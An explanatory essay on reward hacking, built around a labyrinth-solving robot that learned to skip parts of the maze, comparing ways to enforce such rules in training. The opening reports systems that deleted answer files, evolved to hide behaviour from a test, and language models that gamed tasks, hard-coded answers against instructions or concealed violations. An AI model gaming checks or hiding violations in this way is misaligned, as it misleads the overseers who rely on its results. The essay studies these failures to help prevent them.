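But similar behaviour can arise without any understanding. Lehman and colleagues describe an evolutionary algorithm that repaired software and scored programs by comparing their output with correct answers stored in files. One program deleted the files, and the scoring software then gave perfect marks to it and its competitors. Another experiment used a test to remove simulated organisms that reproduced quickly. The organisms evolved to stop reproducing whenever they received the test's inputs, so the test failed to remove the fast reproducers. An observer could easily describe the first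 case as tampering and the second as concealment, although neither system could state a rule.

A model's written reasoning is also an uncertain guide to what caused its behaviour. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that models mentioned opportunities for gaming more often after reinforcement learning, but couldn't tell whether the models had started to reason about these opportunities or only to write that reasoning down. For most of the leading models, they could see only a summary of the reasoning or none of it.

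They therefore also varied how much the models reasoned. More reasoning should reduce gaming if gaming is a reflex, because the model has a chance to reconsider, and increase it if gaming is purposeful, because the model is better able to succeed at it. All six models gamed more at high effort than at low effort, which favours the purposeful explanation. However, the error bars overlapped for three of the six, and every model had at least one setting where more effort reduced gaming. The two Claude models gamed at least as much with no reasoning as with any amount of it, which looks more like a reflex.

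The models may have learned the habit of gaming tasks during training, from exploits that were rewarded, much as CyberRunner did. After reinforcement learning on programming problems, gaming rose by an average of 301% in the programming settings and 43% in the others. The researchers had no access to the leading models' training runs, so they couldn't check whether those models learned it this way.

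The researchers tested this more directly by telling the models not to use the specific exploit in each setting. Gaming fell for every model except Claude Sonnet 3.7, whose rate was already low, and it fell almost to zero in the sales setting. The models could evidently follow the rule there, so some of the earlier violations may have come from uncertainty about what the task allowed. The instruction helped much less in the programming settings. A vague prompt can't explain why a model hard-codes answers after being told not to, though the model may have failed to apply the instruction rather than chosen to ignore it.

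The evidence supports calling some runs deliberate in this limited sense, especially where a model states the rule or hides the violation, but it doesn't support calling all cheating by language models deliberate. The difference matters for prevention because a written rule can reduce gaming by a language model but would have had no effect on CyberRunner. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues expect such instructions to work less well in real use, where designers don't know every exploit in advance.

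## Ending the run when part of the maze is skipped

Bi and D'Andrea enforce the ban on skipping by ending the run. Skipping part of the maze leads to a terminal state, as falling into a hole does, and the sum of future rewards from that state is 0.

The preprint mentions no extra penalty for cheating, so a robot that skips part of the maze loses only the reward it could still have earned. When the ball falls into a hole, the robot loses this reward automatically, because the ball can't go any further. But a ball that has skipped a corridor could still roll on to the finish, so the software has to end the run, and somebody has to carry the ball back to the start.

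### How the end of a run reaches the policy

The policy learns about the rule through DreamerV3's continue predictor. The rule sets the flag c in the stored data to 0 at a skip, and the predictor can learn to expect this. An earlier version of the algorithm did much the same with the discount factor, recording 0.999 for steps within a run and zero for terminal steps (*Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models*, 2020).

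Hafner and colleagues train the continue predictor by logistic regression. It outputs the probability that the run continues, and its error is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to the outcome. If it predicts a 99% chance that the run continues after a skip and the run ends, the error is −ln 0.01, or about 4.6. At 50%, the error is about 0.7. Confident mistakes therefore cause large corrections, and a few recorded skips may be enough to change the prediction.

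In the worked example, legal play from step 200 was worth 0.33, while a 30% skip brought 0.30 at once and 0.27 from the rest of the route. If the predictor gives the run a probability p of continuing after the skip, only the 0.27 shrinks, and the skip is worth about

0.30 + 0.27p

This drops below the legal 0.33 only when p is under about 0.12, so the policy has no incentive to stop skipping until the predictor assigns a fairly high probability to the run ending after a skip.

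The predictor learns this from examples, so CyberRunner probably had to skip part of the maze several times before the rule had much effect. Mirroring may have reduced that number, because each recorded skip also served as an example in three other orientations if the mirrored sequences kept their flags.

Old data could have had the opposite effect. If the team added the rule partway through training and kept the replay buffer, the buffer would have held both older skips that didn't end the run and newer ones that did. A predictor trained on equal numbers of both, with nothing to tell them apart, would settle near p = 0.5, and the skip would still be worth 0.44. Clearing the buffer or correcting the old flags would avoid this, but the preprint doesn't say whether the team had to do either.

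### Whether the robot still earns the jump

Setting c to 0 cancels only the rewards that follow. Read literally, the preprint's formula still gives the robot a reward for the crossing step, equal to the whole jump in the path coordinate, before the run ends.

The software may not work this way. A programmer could set the reward to zero at that step with one extra line, and a short description of the method might not mention it. CyberRunner's *Train* page lists the commands for starting a training run but doesn't explain how the software scores a skip. The team has released its code, and CyberRunner's *Installation* page gives the address, so a reader can check what the current version does. That version may differ from the one that ran in 2023. The preprint and the documentation leave the point unsettled, and it makes a large difference to the incentive:

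| Choice at step 200 | Return if the jump earns nothing | Return if the jump earns its full reward |
|---|---|---|
| Legal play | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Skip 5% of the route | 0 | 0.05 |
| Skip 30% | 0 | 0.30 |
| Skip 40% | 0 | 0.40 |

If the software withholds the reward for the jump, every skip is clearly worse than legal play. If it rewards the jump, the rule strongly discourages small skips but barely discourages a 30% skip. Skipping a third of the route earns as much as legal play, and skipping 40% earns more. This is a bad pattern for a rule against cheating, because the rule is weakest against the largest skips.

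The risk of falling lowers the break-even point. A robot that often loses the ball has less legal return ahead, so it gives up less by ending the run. If the danger is spread evenly along the route and the ball moves at full speed, a policy that finishes 76% of its legal runs breaks even at a skip of 31%, one that finishes half at 28%, and one that finishes a tenth at 20%. A 30% skip is unprofitable only if the policy finishes more than about two-thirds of its legal runs, and early in training CyberRunner finished far fewer. A policy could learn to take the reward for the skip, end the run and start again, and so get little practice on the rest of the maze.

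The crossing can also fail, which makes skipping less worthwhile. If the ball falls into a hole in one attempt in five, before it earns the reward for the jump, a skip has to cover 42% of the route to break even.

The shortcut's position also matters. Suppose that 10% of the route remains and the ball can skip straight to the finish. Legal play is worth 0.088 and the skip is worth 0.10. Ending the run takes away no future reward, because reaching the finish would have ended it anyway. If the software rewards jumps, this rule can't deter any shortcut that lands on the finish, however small.

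The published results fit either version of the software. The successful run shown in the preprint follows the route, which would happen if skips earned nothing or if the board had no skip large enough to be worth taking. The preprint doesn't divide the 12 failed test runs into falls and skips.

Sun, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP*, give the general condition under which ending a run enforces a rule. They add a termination reward, rₑ, when a policy breaks the rule. The best achievable return is then the larger of two numbers:

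max{best return within the rules, best return up to and including the violation + rₑ}

The rule holds for the best policy only if rₑ is low enough to make the first number larger. Their proof covers tasks with no chance events, a fixed number of steps and undiscounted rewards, but the same comparison applies to the labyrinth. If CyberRunner's software rewards the jump and adds nothing else, rₑ is 0, which is too high for a 40% skip at step 200. A penalty of 0.07 would be just enough. A penalty of 1, the reward for the whole route, would be enough for any skip, because no jump can be longer than the route. Withholding the reward for the jump also works and doesn't require choosing a penalty.

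Some designers make this value explicit. The MetaDrive driving simulator's documentation page *Reward, Cost, Termination, and Step Information* describes a reward for progress along the lane and a separate terminal reward that applies when the car reaches its destination or leaves the road.

### Recognising a skip

The preprint doesn't describe how the software detects that the ball has skipped part of the maze. The simplest test would be to end the run when the path coordinate, which the software already computes 55 times a second, rises by more than a set threshold in one step. In the earlier examples, ordinary rolling adds about half a centimetre per step, cutting a corner legally adds 2 cm at once, and crossing between corridors adds 23 cm. A threshold of 5 cm would separate the crossing from the two legal moves.

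This test would miss any skip below 5 cm, and a policy that took five 4 cm skips in one run would save as much distance as one that took a single 20 cm skip. The software could also limit progress over a longer period. A ball at 30 cm per second rolls 15 cm in half a second, so a gain of 25 cm in that time would be suspicious. But small skips spread over a whole run would still go undetected.

A threshold can also end legal runs. Bi and D'Andrea's software finds the blue ball by searching for its colour around the last estimated position. If it briefly mistook another blue patch or a reflection for the ball, the estimated position could move into the next corridor and the path coordinate would jump. Even one false alarm per 10,000 camera frames would end about 8% of 15.73-second legal runs early.

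Waiting until three frames in a row agree would take only 55 milliseconds and remove isolated errors. Other errors can persist across frames because each search starts from the previous estimate. The software would also compute a reward for the jump before confirming the skip, but this is easy to correct because the run enters the replay buffer only after it ends.

If the reference line is badly placed, the software can end a valid run even when it tracks the ball accurately. Suppose, again with invented dimensions, that two legs of the line are 3 cm apart, the ball has a radius of 6 mm, and the thin wall between the legs is 7 mm to one side of the midline. When the ball touches the wall from the wider side, its centre is 1 mm past the midline. The nearest point on the route is then in the next corridor, so the software registers a skip although the ball is where it should be. Moving a few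 waypoints would fix this, but somebody would first have to notice why the runs were ending.

The designer could also draw virtual walls across the gaps that allow shortcuts, and the software could end the run when the straight line between two successive ball positions crosses one. Checking only the real walls would catch almost nothing, because the shortcuts are in places without walls. Virtual walls catch small skips as well as large ones, but only at gaps the designer has found, and CyberRunner may find others. A virtual wall close to a fast legal path would also end some legal runs when the ball strays over it by a millimetre.

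The software could instead check for skipped stretches. It would keep an ordered list of gates that a legal run must pass through, and end the run when the ball reaches one gate without having passed the one before. This would work no matter how or where the ball left the route. The check wouldn't detect a skip between two neighbouring gates, so the gates have to be close enough together. They also have to be wide enough to include a fast ball that strays from the line in a bend. The software would detect a skip only when the ball reaches the next gate. By then the agent will have been rewarded for the jump and perhaps for some further progress, and the software would have to remove both rewards.

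With gates, whether a run ends also depends on which gates the ball has already passed. Two balls can be in the same place at the same speed when only one has missed a gate. CyberRunner's inputs don't include a list of gates passed, so its memory would have to keep track of them. With a threshold or a virtual wall, the software can determine whether to end the run from two successive positions.

The policy also learns from the mistakes of whichever test the software uses. Random false alarms mostly waste practice, but a false alarm that always occurs at the same spot teaches the policy to avoid that spot as if there were a hole in it, so the robot may give up a fast legal path.

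### Evidence from other tasks

Sun and colleagues call a rule loose if the best policy would obey it anyway, and tight if it excludes the policy that would otherwise score highest. For CyberRunner, the ban on falling into holes is loose, because a fall already prevents further progress. The ban on skipping parts of the maze is tight, because the highest-scoring policy would otherwise skip them.

To test strict rules, Sun and colleagues built a simulated maze in which an agent had to reach a goal without stepping into lava. The agent had 32 steps, lost 0.1 points per step and gained 30 at the goal. Their method, which ended the run at the first contact with lava, succeeded 10 times out of 10 in the easy maze and 8 out of 10 in the hard one. The three methods they compared it with, including two standard methods for learning under constraints, succeeded at most 4 times in the easy maze and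 at most twice in the hard one.

Sun and colleagues had found that an agent whose runs end early sees only a small part of the maze, so they also added a network that summarises its recent steps and helps it deal with unfamiliar places. In a separate test where every run began in the same place, the agent with this network learned much better than the one without it. The maze results are therefore evidence for the two methods combined, and it is unclear how well early termination would have worked by itself.

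Termination had a clearer benefit in three simulated walking tasks, where the run ended if the agent fell over. Agents learned to walk only when this rule was in place. However, these rules were loose, so they are more like ending a CyberRunner run when the ball falls into a hole than ending it when the ball takes a shortcut.

Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues (2024), in *CaT*, short for "Constraints as Terminations", applied the idea to a four-legged robot, Solo-12. The robot had to obey more than 60 limits, on such things as the torque in its joints and the force of its feet on the ground. In their method a violation ends the future rewards only with some probability δ, which grows with the size of the violation:

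δ = max over all rules of [p × (violation ÷ largest recent violation)]

The ratio can't exceed 1, and p is the highest probability allowed for that rule. For hard rules, such as the ban on the robot's body hitting something, p is 1. For soft rules, it rises from 0.05 to 0.25 during training, so the robot can explore at first but has to obey more strictly later. The algorithm multiplies the rewards by 1 − δ, including the reward at the step of the violation, rather than ending the run at random. At δ = 1 that step earns nothing, so this method would have withheld the reward for CyberRunner's jump.

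The researchers compared four methods in simulation on flat ground, with four training runs each:

| Method | Total reward | Time above the torque limit |
|---|---|---|
| End rewards at any violation | 0 | – |
| Treat every rule as hard | 0 | – |
| N-P3O, a penalty method | 593 | 8% |
| CaT | 683 | 0.5% |

A version that ended rewards at any violation failed completely. Chane-Sane and colleagues suggest that an untrained robot always breaks at least one of its many rules, so it gets no reward to learn from. They modelled this version on Sun and colleagues' method but apparently left out the network that summarises recent steps, so its failure doesn't show that the full method would have failed.

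In CyberRunner, the ball starts without having broken either of the two rules, and even a poor policy makes some legal progress before the first hole. The failure on the walking robot is therefore weak evidence against a strict rule in the labyrinth.

A soft rule would probably be too weak to prevent skips. The 30% skip was worth 0.57 in total before the team intervened. With δ at 0.25, the highest value for a soft rule, it would still be worth 0.43, more than the legal 0.33. δ would have to be at least 0.42 to remove the skip's advantage. Soft rules can work on a walking robot because its violations often last for many steps and the reductions multiply, so ten steps at a δ of 0.25 leave only 6% of the later rewards. A skip happens in a single step, so the rule against it should be hard.

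The researchers then transferred policies from simulation to the real Solo-12 and tested them on stairs, a slope and a platform about as high as the robot's body. Over 160 attempts, the robot got past the obstacle 79% of the time and exceeded the torque limit 0.5% of the time. This is good evidence that termination can enforce physical limits on a real machine, but weaker evidence that it can prevent shortcuts, because none of the rules concerned the order of a route.

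### What ending runs costs

A ball that skips ahead lands on a later stretch of the maze that a beginner rarely reaches by legal play. If the run continued, the robot could practise there. Sun and colleagues show that ending runs can reduce the practice needed when the forbidden states are of no use to a legal policy. In their worst-case analysis, forbidding 400 of 1,000 states reduces it by a factor of at least 1.7. This saving doesn't carry over to the labyrinth, because the corridor after a skip is forbidden only to a ball that got there illegally, and a legal run has to pass through it too.

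Chane-Sane and colleagues point out that ending the future rewards doesn't require putting the robot back at the start. The labyrinth software could record the end of a run at the skip and treat the rest of the ball's roll as a new run, starting where the ball landed. This would keep the practice without letting later rewards count in favour of the skip. It would also have saved some of the work of putting the ball back by hand. Bi and D'Andrea don't report trying it, and nobody has measured how much the lost practice slowed CyberRunner's learning.

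Termination can also make a policy too cautious. The real Solo-12 often would not climb stairs sideways and succeeded in only 42.5% of attempts. When the researchers added a rule that the robot must follow the commanded speed, success on these stairs rose to 85%, but over all obstacles the robot exceeded the torque limit 1.7% of the time, up from 0.5%. In another version, rules for a natural walking style, such as keeping the body level, applied on all terrain instead of only on flat ground. Average success was only 34%, because a robot can't climb onto a platform without tilting.

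In the labyrinth, some caution near a gap is reasonable. In the worked example, a fast legal line with a 5% chance of an accidental illegal crossing has to save about 0.3 seconds to be worth the risk. If the software also ends legal runs near the gap, the line has to save more, and the robot becomes slower than the rules require.

Negative rewards create a different problem, because they give the agent a reason to end the run. Under the penalty of one point per step considered earlier, legal play from step 200 would lose 288 points with discounting. A skip or a fall would end the penalties at once, so the best policy would be to drop the ball into the nearest hole. The lava maze has a mild form of this problem. An agent that hasn't found the goal can lose up to 3.2 points by wandering, so stepping into lava looks better unless rₑ is below −3.2.

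Chane-Sane and colleagues therefore assume that rewards are never negative. *SoloParkour* (2024), which later used their method for a robot climbing obstacles, adds a bonus of 0.5 at every step and sets any total that is still negative to zero.

CyberRunner's progress reward is negative only when the ball rolls backwards, so ending a run usually means losing future reward. If the agent did start to gain by ending runs early, a small bonus per step could fix it. A bonus equal to the reward for one step of ordinary progress would cancel the penalty for rolling backwards at full speed. The bonus would have to be about 12 times larger before keeping the ball still earned as much reward as finishing in 15.73 seconds.

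## Other ways to build the rule into training

Ending the run is one way to enforce the ban on skipping, but it deprives the robot of practice on the rest of the maze. The ETH team could also have measured progress differently, penalized each skip, overridden the tilts that lead to one, or changed the board. Each of these could stop the U-turn shortcut under some conditions. They differ mainly in what the designer has to know before training starts.

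### Measuring progress with a memory

As shown earlier, CyberRunner's progress reward adds up to the same undiscounted total for every finished run, with or without a skip. Measuring the ball's current position better doesn't change this, so the progress measure has to depend on how the ball got there.

Rewarding the ball for shortening its distance to the finish, measured around the walls, would not prevent shortcuts through real gaps. It would prevent false jumps where the drawn line runs off-centre in its corridor. But at a real gap, the shortest way to the finish leads through the gap, so the reward would guide the ball to the shortcut. The designer could mark the gap as closed in the software's plan of the board, but the real ball could still roll through. Doing so 10 cm before the U-turn would shorten the remaining distance by about 20 cm at once, nearly the same jump as before.

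A better fix is to search for the nearest path point only near the last one:

l(k+1) = the point between l(k) − W and l(k) + W that is closest to the ball

Here W limits how far the path coordinate can move in one step. In the earlier example, ordinary rolling adds about half a centimetre per step and cutting a corner adds 2 cm, so a W of 3 cm allows both. When the ball crosses between the corridors 10 cm before the U-turn, the nearest point on the second leg is 23 cm further along the route, which is out of range. The path coordinate therefore stays on the first leg, and the crossing earns no reward.

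If the ball then rolls on along the second corridor, away from the turn, the closest point on the first leg moves backwards, and the robot loses a centimetre of progress for every centimetre the ball rolls. To earn any more reward, the robot has to bring the ball back to the turn. If the software also used this coordinate for the path points in CyberRunner's inputs, those points would keep pointing toward the turn, giving the policy the information it needs to correct the mistake.

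The windowed search still rewards cuts shorter than 3 cm. It can also lose track of a ball that followed the legal route. At 30 cm per second, the ball rounds the U-turn in only about six frames, and if the camera misses it there, the path coordinate can get stuck on the first leg. The robot then loses reward for rolling the ball the right way. Searching the whole route whenever the camera finds the ball again would fix this, but it would also reward the robot for a shortcut the ball took while out of sight.

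MetaDrive also measures progress locally, by projecting the car's old and new positions onto the same reference lane at each step and rewarding the difference. A ball rolling sideways between two parallel corridors would earn almost nothing, because both positions project to nearly the same place. But once the software switched its reference to the second corridor, the ball could earn the normal reward for the rest of the route.

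As the worked example showed, withholding only the reward for the jump is enough to deter a skilled policy. But a policy that loses more than about three balls in ten on the skipped stretch would still earn more by skipping it, assuming that the falls are spread evenly and the rest of the route is safe. To deter an unskilled policy, the software must also withhold the later rewards, as the windowed search does.

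MetaDrive has an optional setting that multiplies the progress reward by a factor for staying near the centre of the lane:

m = 1 − 2 × (distance from the centre) ÷ (lane width), but never below 0

This works much better against the jump than subtracting a penalty for distance, which would apply for only a few steps. The jump happens at the midline between the corridors, where m is close to zero. With legs 3 cm apart and a ball that moves 5.5 mm per step, the robot would be rewarded for about 18% of the 23 cm on average, or 4 cm. But a ball that legally cuts a corner 1 cm inside the line would keep only a third of its progress reward. MetaDrive leaves this setting off by default, and Bi and D'Andrea's objection to penalising distance from the line also applies to it.

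### Paying for gates

Gates can determine the reward as well as the end of a run. The software can give 1 point for each gate, but only if the ball has passed all the earlier ones. With gates 5 cm apart, a ball that skips 23 cm misses at least four of them. The first gate it missed is back in the first corridor, and the ball earns no more points until it returns to that gate.

The software can also keep the dense progress reward and cap the path coordinate at the next gate the ball hasn't passed. The crossing then earns at most 5 cm of progress, and rolling further earns nothing. The ball can still skip most of the distance between two neighbouring gates without losing reward, so the gate spacing limits the gain from each shortcut.

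Robots have learned to solve physical marble mazes from rewards for passing through gates. In *Sim-to-Real Transfer Learning using Robustified Controllers in Robotic Tasks involving Complex Dynamics* (2018), van Baar, Sullivan and colleagues mounted a circular maze on a robot arm. Its corridors are concentric rings, and the marble reaches the centre through openings in the ring walls. The robot received +1 each time the marble passed through an opening toward the centre, −1 each time it passed through one in the other direction, and 0 otherwise, so rolling back and forth through the same opening earned nothing overall. A successful run passed through four openings and earned 4 points.

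This maze couldn't test whether gates prevent shortcuts, because the walls already force the marble through the rings in order. It does show roughly how hard it is to learn from such rare rewards. Learning entirely on the real robot took about 3.5 million steps, or roughly 226 hours at 4.3 steps per second. CyberRunner needed 5 hours with its dense reward, although its board, algorithm and control rate were also different. The researchers considered adding a reward for following the path but wanted a method that didn't depend on the maze's geometry. Instead, they gave the learning system two auxiliary training tasks, one of which helped it predict the rare rewards.

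Training in simulation first saved most of the robot's time. When the friction, the marble's mass and the camera delay varied between simulated runs, the policy needed only about 55,000 further steps on the real robot, which took less than four hours. Without this variation, it needed about 220,000 steps and still failed occasionally.

Adding a second marble made the size of the gate rewards important. With one marble already in the centre, letting it escape lost 1 point and moving the other marble one ring inward earned 1 point, so doing both left the total unchanged. Van Baar and colleagues raised the rewards to 1, 2, 4 and 8 from the outermost gate to the innermost, to encourage marbles to stay near the centre. After training in simulation and about 225,000 further steps on the robot, the system succeeded about 75% of the time. If the labyrinth used rewards that grow like this, the software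 would have to check that the ball passed the gates in order. Otherwise, a ball that skipped from the first gate straight to the last would still collect 9 of the 15 points.

Stork, Tichelmann and colleagues (2021), in *Behavior-based Neuroevolutionary Training in Reinforcement Learning*, rewarded a robot for reaching new positions instead of passing through gates. The robot, a UR10e arm, tilted a Lego maze, and with each action the marble rolled in a straight line. The robot received 0.1 for each new position and 10 for reaching the goal. It lost 0.25 for returning to an old position and 0.75 for hitting a wall. The route requires 23 correct actions, and the robot learned it after about 1,000 to 1,600 actions on average, depending on the learning method.

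But the robot also learned to take more rewarded actions than it needed, apparently by making detours through unvisited parts of the maze. Stork and colleagues blame the bonus for new positions. Their method also ranked policies by the number of correct actions, so a detour through new positions improved a policy's rank. In the labyrinth, such a bonus would slightly discourage skipping, because skipped positions would earn no bonus, but it would also reward exploring dead ends.

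Hugging Face's *OpenEnv documentation* describes a software maze with the same penalties for revisits and invalid moves and the same reward at the exit. It has a penalty of 0.05 per move instead of a bonus for new positions. This penalty lowers the return from detours, but it also lowers the return from the legal route, so a shortcut would become more attractive.

Drone racing combines ordered gates with a dense reward. Swift, the University of Zurich drone that beat human champions in races held in 2022, earned most of its reward in training for getting closer to the next gate. Apart from a scaling factor, the reward was

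r(k) = d(k) − d(k+1)

where d is the straight-line distance to the centre of that gate. If the drone misses a gate, that gate remains the target, and flying on toward later ones lowers the reward. A straight line works well in open air. In the labyrinth it would often lead through a wall or over a hole, so the gates would have to be close together or the distance would have to follow the route.

### Charging for violations

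The software can leave the progress reward unchanged, subtract a fixed penalty w for each skip, and let the run continue. In the worked example, w must be more than 0.24, the gain from the 30% skip. A penalty of 1 is again enough for any skip.

A large penalty also discourages fast legal play, because the robot receives it for accidents too. Suppose a fast legal line has a 5% chance of sending the ball through the gap. With a penalty of 1, the line has to save about 0.7 seconds to be worth the risk, compared with 0.3 seconds if the run ends and the jump earns nothing. A penalty just above 0.24 would interfere less with legal play, but the designer would have to know how much the best skip gains, which changes as the policy improves.

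Racing agents need a similar penalty, because cutting a corner of the track is the same problem as skipping a corridor. The Gran Turismo agents of 2024 and 2025 are penalized for time off the track. The earlier Gran Turismo Sophy, the Sony AI agent that beat champion drivers in races, received no progress reward while it was off the course. It also received a penalty that grew with its speed, or with the square of its speed on most tracks, because a fast cut can gain the most.

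A penalty for time off the course would be weak in the labyrinth, because the ball crosses between corridors in about six steps. Sophy's other measure would be more useful. If the designer marks a strip along the midline of the gap as out of bounds, and makes it wider than the ball moves in one step, the jump in progress happens inside the strip and earns no reward. MetaDrive goes further by replacing that step's progress reward with −5 and ending the run when a car leaves the road.

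Choosing penalties gets much harder when there are several rules. Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021), in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, tested this in a simulated game arena where an agent had to reach a goal. They tried seven penalty sizes for each rule, from 0.1 to 10 times the scale of the main reward, and trained one agent for every combination:

| Rules | Training runs | Result |
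|---|---|---|
| Look at a marker 90% of the time | 7 | All obeyed the rule, and many also did well at the task |
| Also stay out of lava 99% of the time | 49 | 2 obeyed both rules and did well |
| Also keep enough energy 99% of the time | 343 | None obeyed all three rules and did well |

Low penalties had too little effect on behaviour, while high ones distracted the agent from reaching the goal. A finer search might have found good combinations, but each attempt took 3 million training steps. CyberRunner would have needed about 15 hours of real play for that many steps.

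A constrained Markov decision process lets the designer set a limit on violations instead of choosing their price. The software keeps a constraint cost C, a signal for rule violations that is separate from the reward. (MetaDrive provides one too, with a cost of 1 for leaving the road.) The learning system then looks for the policy π that solves

maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

J_R is the expected return, J_C is the expected total of the constraint cost, and d is the limit. The usual way to solve this is to train the policy on R − λC, where the Lagrange multiplier λ acts as an adjustable penalty. After measuring how often the policy breaks the rule, the software updates the multiplier:

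λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C − d))

The constant η sets the size of the adjustment. If the policy breaks the rule too often, λ rises. If it stays under the limit, λ falls, and the reward again has more influence on training.

Suppose the robot skips in 40% of its runs, d is 1% of runs and η is 0.5. Starting from zero, λ reaches 0.39 after two updates if the policy hasn't changed in between. This is more than the 0.24 that the robot gains by skipping, so the policy learns to stop. Once it has stopped completely, λ falls by 0.005 per update. After 30 of these updates, λ is back at 0.24, and any further drop makes skipping worthwhile again. The method finds the right penalty without the designer having to know it, but the robot may return to the shortcut from time to time.

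A limit above zero also permits some cheating. Roy and colleagues point out that the best policy under such limits may have to be random. For example, a robot that skips at random in 1% of its runs would satisfy a 1% limit. Setting d to zero avoids this, but then λ can never fall, and every accident or false alarm raises it.

A multiplier that keeps rising can destabilize training. Roy and colleagues gave an agent an impossible rule, never to touch the ground, for 7.5 million steps, then replaced it with one the agent could obey. With ordinary multipliers, training became unstable and performance collapsed. They prevented this by rescaling the multipliers so that they and the weight on the main reward always added up to 1.

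Their method worked well when any one of five rules applied alone. With all five at once, the agent obeyed the rules but never learned to reach the goal. Learning to reach it would have meant breaking some rules along the way, so training got stuck on a policy that did nothing useful. The researchers solved this by also requiring the agent to reach its goal in 99% of runs, and by using that requirement's multiplier to strengthen the main reward. In a larger simulated world with four rules, the agent learned to do the task within the rules, but this took up to 50 million steps. These are good results for simulated games, but they don't show that the method would be practical on a board where a million steps take five hours.

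Roy and colleagues limit the share of time steps on which an agent breaks a rule, such as 1% for standing in lava. This makes sense for lava, since an agent may stand in it for a long time, but a skip in the labyrinth takes only one step. A 15.73-second run has 865 steps, so a robot could skip eight times and stay under 1%. The designer should count runs with a skip instead, or keep the cost at 1 from the skip until the end of the run. With the second option, a run that skips at step 200 and continues for 405 more steps would break the rule for about two-thirds of its length.

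The policy also needs enough information to connect the penalty with its behaviour. Roy and colleagues included the rate of each type of violation so far in the agent's inputs. CyberRunner has no such input, though its memory could retain a recent skip.

### Blocking the action before it happens

A robot trained with a penalty has to break the rule before it can learn about the penalty. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) proposed a shield, a program that checks the policy's actions before they take effect. The shield can either give the policy a list of safe actions to choose from or let the policy choose freely and replace any unsafe action.

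To build a shield, the designer supplies a precise rule and a simplified model of how the environment can respond. An algorithm treats these as a game between the controller and the environment, and finds all situations from which the controller can obey the rule forever, whatever the environment does. The shield allows only actions that are certain to lead to another of these situations.

Alshiekh and colleagues illustrate this with a tank that must stay below 100 litres. The valve lets in up to 2 litres per second and, once opened, must stay open for at least three seconds. Up to 6 litres could flow in before the controller can close it, so the shield forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres.

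They tested shields in simulations, including two grid worlds, a car driving around a block and the video game Seaquest. The shielded agents never broke the rules the shields enforced, performed at least as well as unshielded agents and often learned faster. Computing a shield took two seconds or less in the tests with a reported time.

The ban on skipping is easy to write as a rule for a shield: the ball must not reach gate n + 1 until it has passed gate n. The model is the hard part. Suppose the ball drifts toward a gap at 10 cm per second, and the shield responds by tilting the plate 5 degrees the other way. By the formula for a ball on a tilted plate, it needs about 8 mm to stop. If the motors and strings take a tenth of a second to respond, the ball rolls another centimetre first. It would then stop 1.8 cm from where the shield intervened, but the midline is only 1.5 cm from the drawn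 line, so a ball that started on the line would already have crossed. (The tilt, the delay and the drift speed are invented.)

A shield that must guarantee the rule is never broken would therefore have to intervene earlier to keep the ball from drifting this fast near any gap. It would also have to allow for the uneven plate and every way the ball could stick or bounce. On a real board, such a shield would probably block many of the fast legal lines that CyberRunner uses.

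Newer shields can allow a small risk instead of requiring certainty. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) demonstrates this in two grid worlds, one where an agent on slippery ground must avoid lava and one where it must avoid an adversary. In the lava world, the software computes how low the agent can still keep its probability of ever falling in, and the designer sets a threshold for the shield. The software generates the model automatically from the grid world's code and computes the shield once, before training. In the adversary world, it computes the shield for the worst possible adversary, so the agent can focus on its task instead of learning to escape by trial and error.

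This removes much of the work when the environment is already a program with exact rules. A wooden labyrinth has no such program to convert. CyberRunner's learned world model could be used instead, but it wouldn't give the same guarantee because it is least reliable in situations the ball has rarely been in. Before the ball first skips part of the maze, those situations include every gap.

A shield that replaces unsafe actions also has to stay on after training. Alshiekh and colleagues explain that the policy may keep choosing those actions because the shield always corrects them. If the ETH team had trained with such a shield and then switched it off for the test runs, the robot might have taken the first illegal shortcut it reached.

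Robot air hockey is a physical table game in which a similar approach is more practical. An arm holds a mallet that has to stay on the table and within its edges, while the joints stay within their own limits. The Robot Air Hockey Challenge of 2023 judged controllers partly on how well they kept to limits like these. A method called ATACOM, which Puze Liu and colleagues have applied to the game, builds the limits into the robot's actions. It writes a limit on the joint positions q as k(q) ≤ 0, adds a slack variable μ that measures the remaining room, and keeps

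k(q) + μ = 0, with μ ≥ 0

The policy can choose only movements that keep this equation true. As the mallet approaches the edge of the table, μ shrinks toward zero, and soon the policy can move the mallet only along the edge or away from it.

These limits apply to the arm, whose joints follow commands in a well-understood way. A labyrinth robot could use the same method to limit the tilt of its plate. But the ban on skipping applies to the ball, which the motors control only indirectly, so the method would enforce it no more reliably than its model predicts how the ball rolls.

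### Changing the board

The simplest solution may be to glue a strip of wood across the gap. The ball then can't take the shortcut, so the software doesn't need to recognise it and the policy doesn't need to learn a rule. A higher wall helps only if the ball hops over the existing one. A transparent cover, like those on the mazes of van Baar and colleagues and of Stork and colleagues, would also prevent hopping. On the UR10e, the cover also let the arm return the marble to the start without human help, by flipping the maze over after each run and rolling the marble back along the cover.

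Bi and D'Andrea wanted to solve the game without modifying it. They note that two earlier projects had replaced the board with simpler layouts and tried to remove unevenness from the surface. Those changes made the ball easier to control, but the results no longer applied to the game that people play. An extra wall would have the same disadvantage on a smaller scale. CyberRunner uses walls to redirect the ball, so a new one could create a faster legal path, and comparing CyberRunner's times with human records would be unfair.

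The designer also has to find every gap. A plan of the board would help, because a ball can pass through any opening wider than itself. But a learning system can find a way past a physical obstacle that its designers thought sufficient, as the robot arm with the disabled gripper did.

### Staying close to a trusted policy

All the methods so far rely on a rule that somebody thought to write down or a gap that somebody thought to close. The penalty that Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan tested against reward hacking needs neither. It keeps the new policy close to a base policy that the designer trusts, by maximising

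(proxy return) − c√χ²

The constant c sets the strength of the penalty, and χ² is the measure of difference between the two policies introduced earlier. If the new policy spends a share p of its time on a particular state and action, and the base policy a share q, then

χ² = (sum of p²/q over all states and actions) − 1

Suppose the base policy crosses the gap by accident once in 1,000 runs of 865 steps, and a cheating policy crosses it in every run of 606 steps. The crossing step alone adds about 2.4 to χ². If the base policy crossed only once in 10,000 runs, that step would add about 24, and if it never crossed, χ² would be infinite. The penalty therefore discourages the shortcut most strongly when the base policy never takes it. It could also discourage tricks unrelated to the route, such as tilting the plate in a way that confuses the camera.

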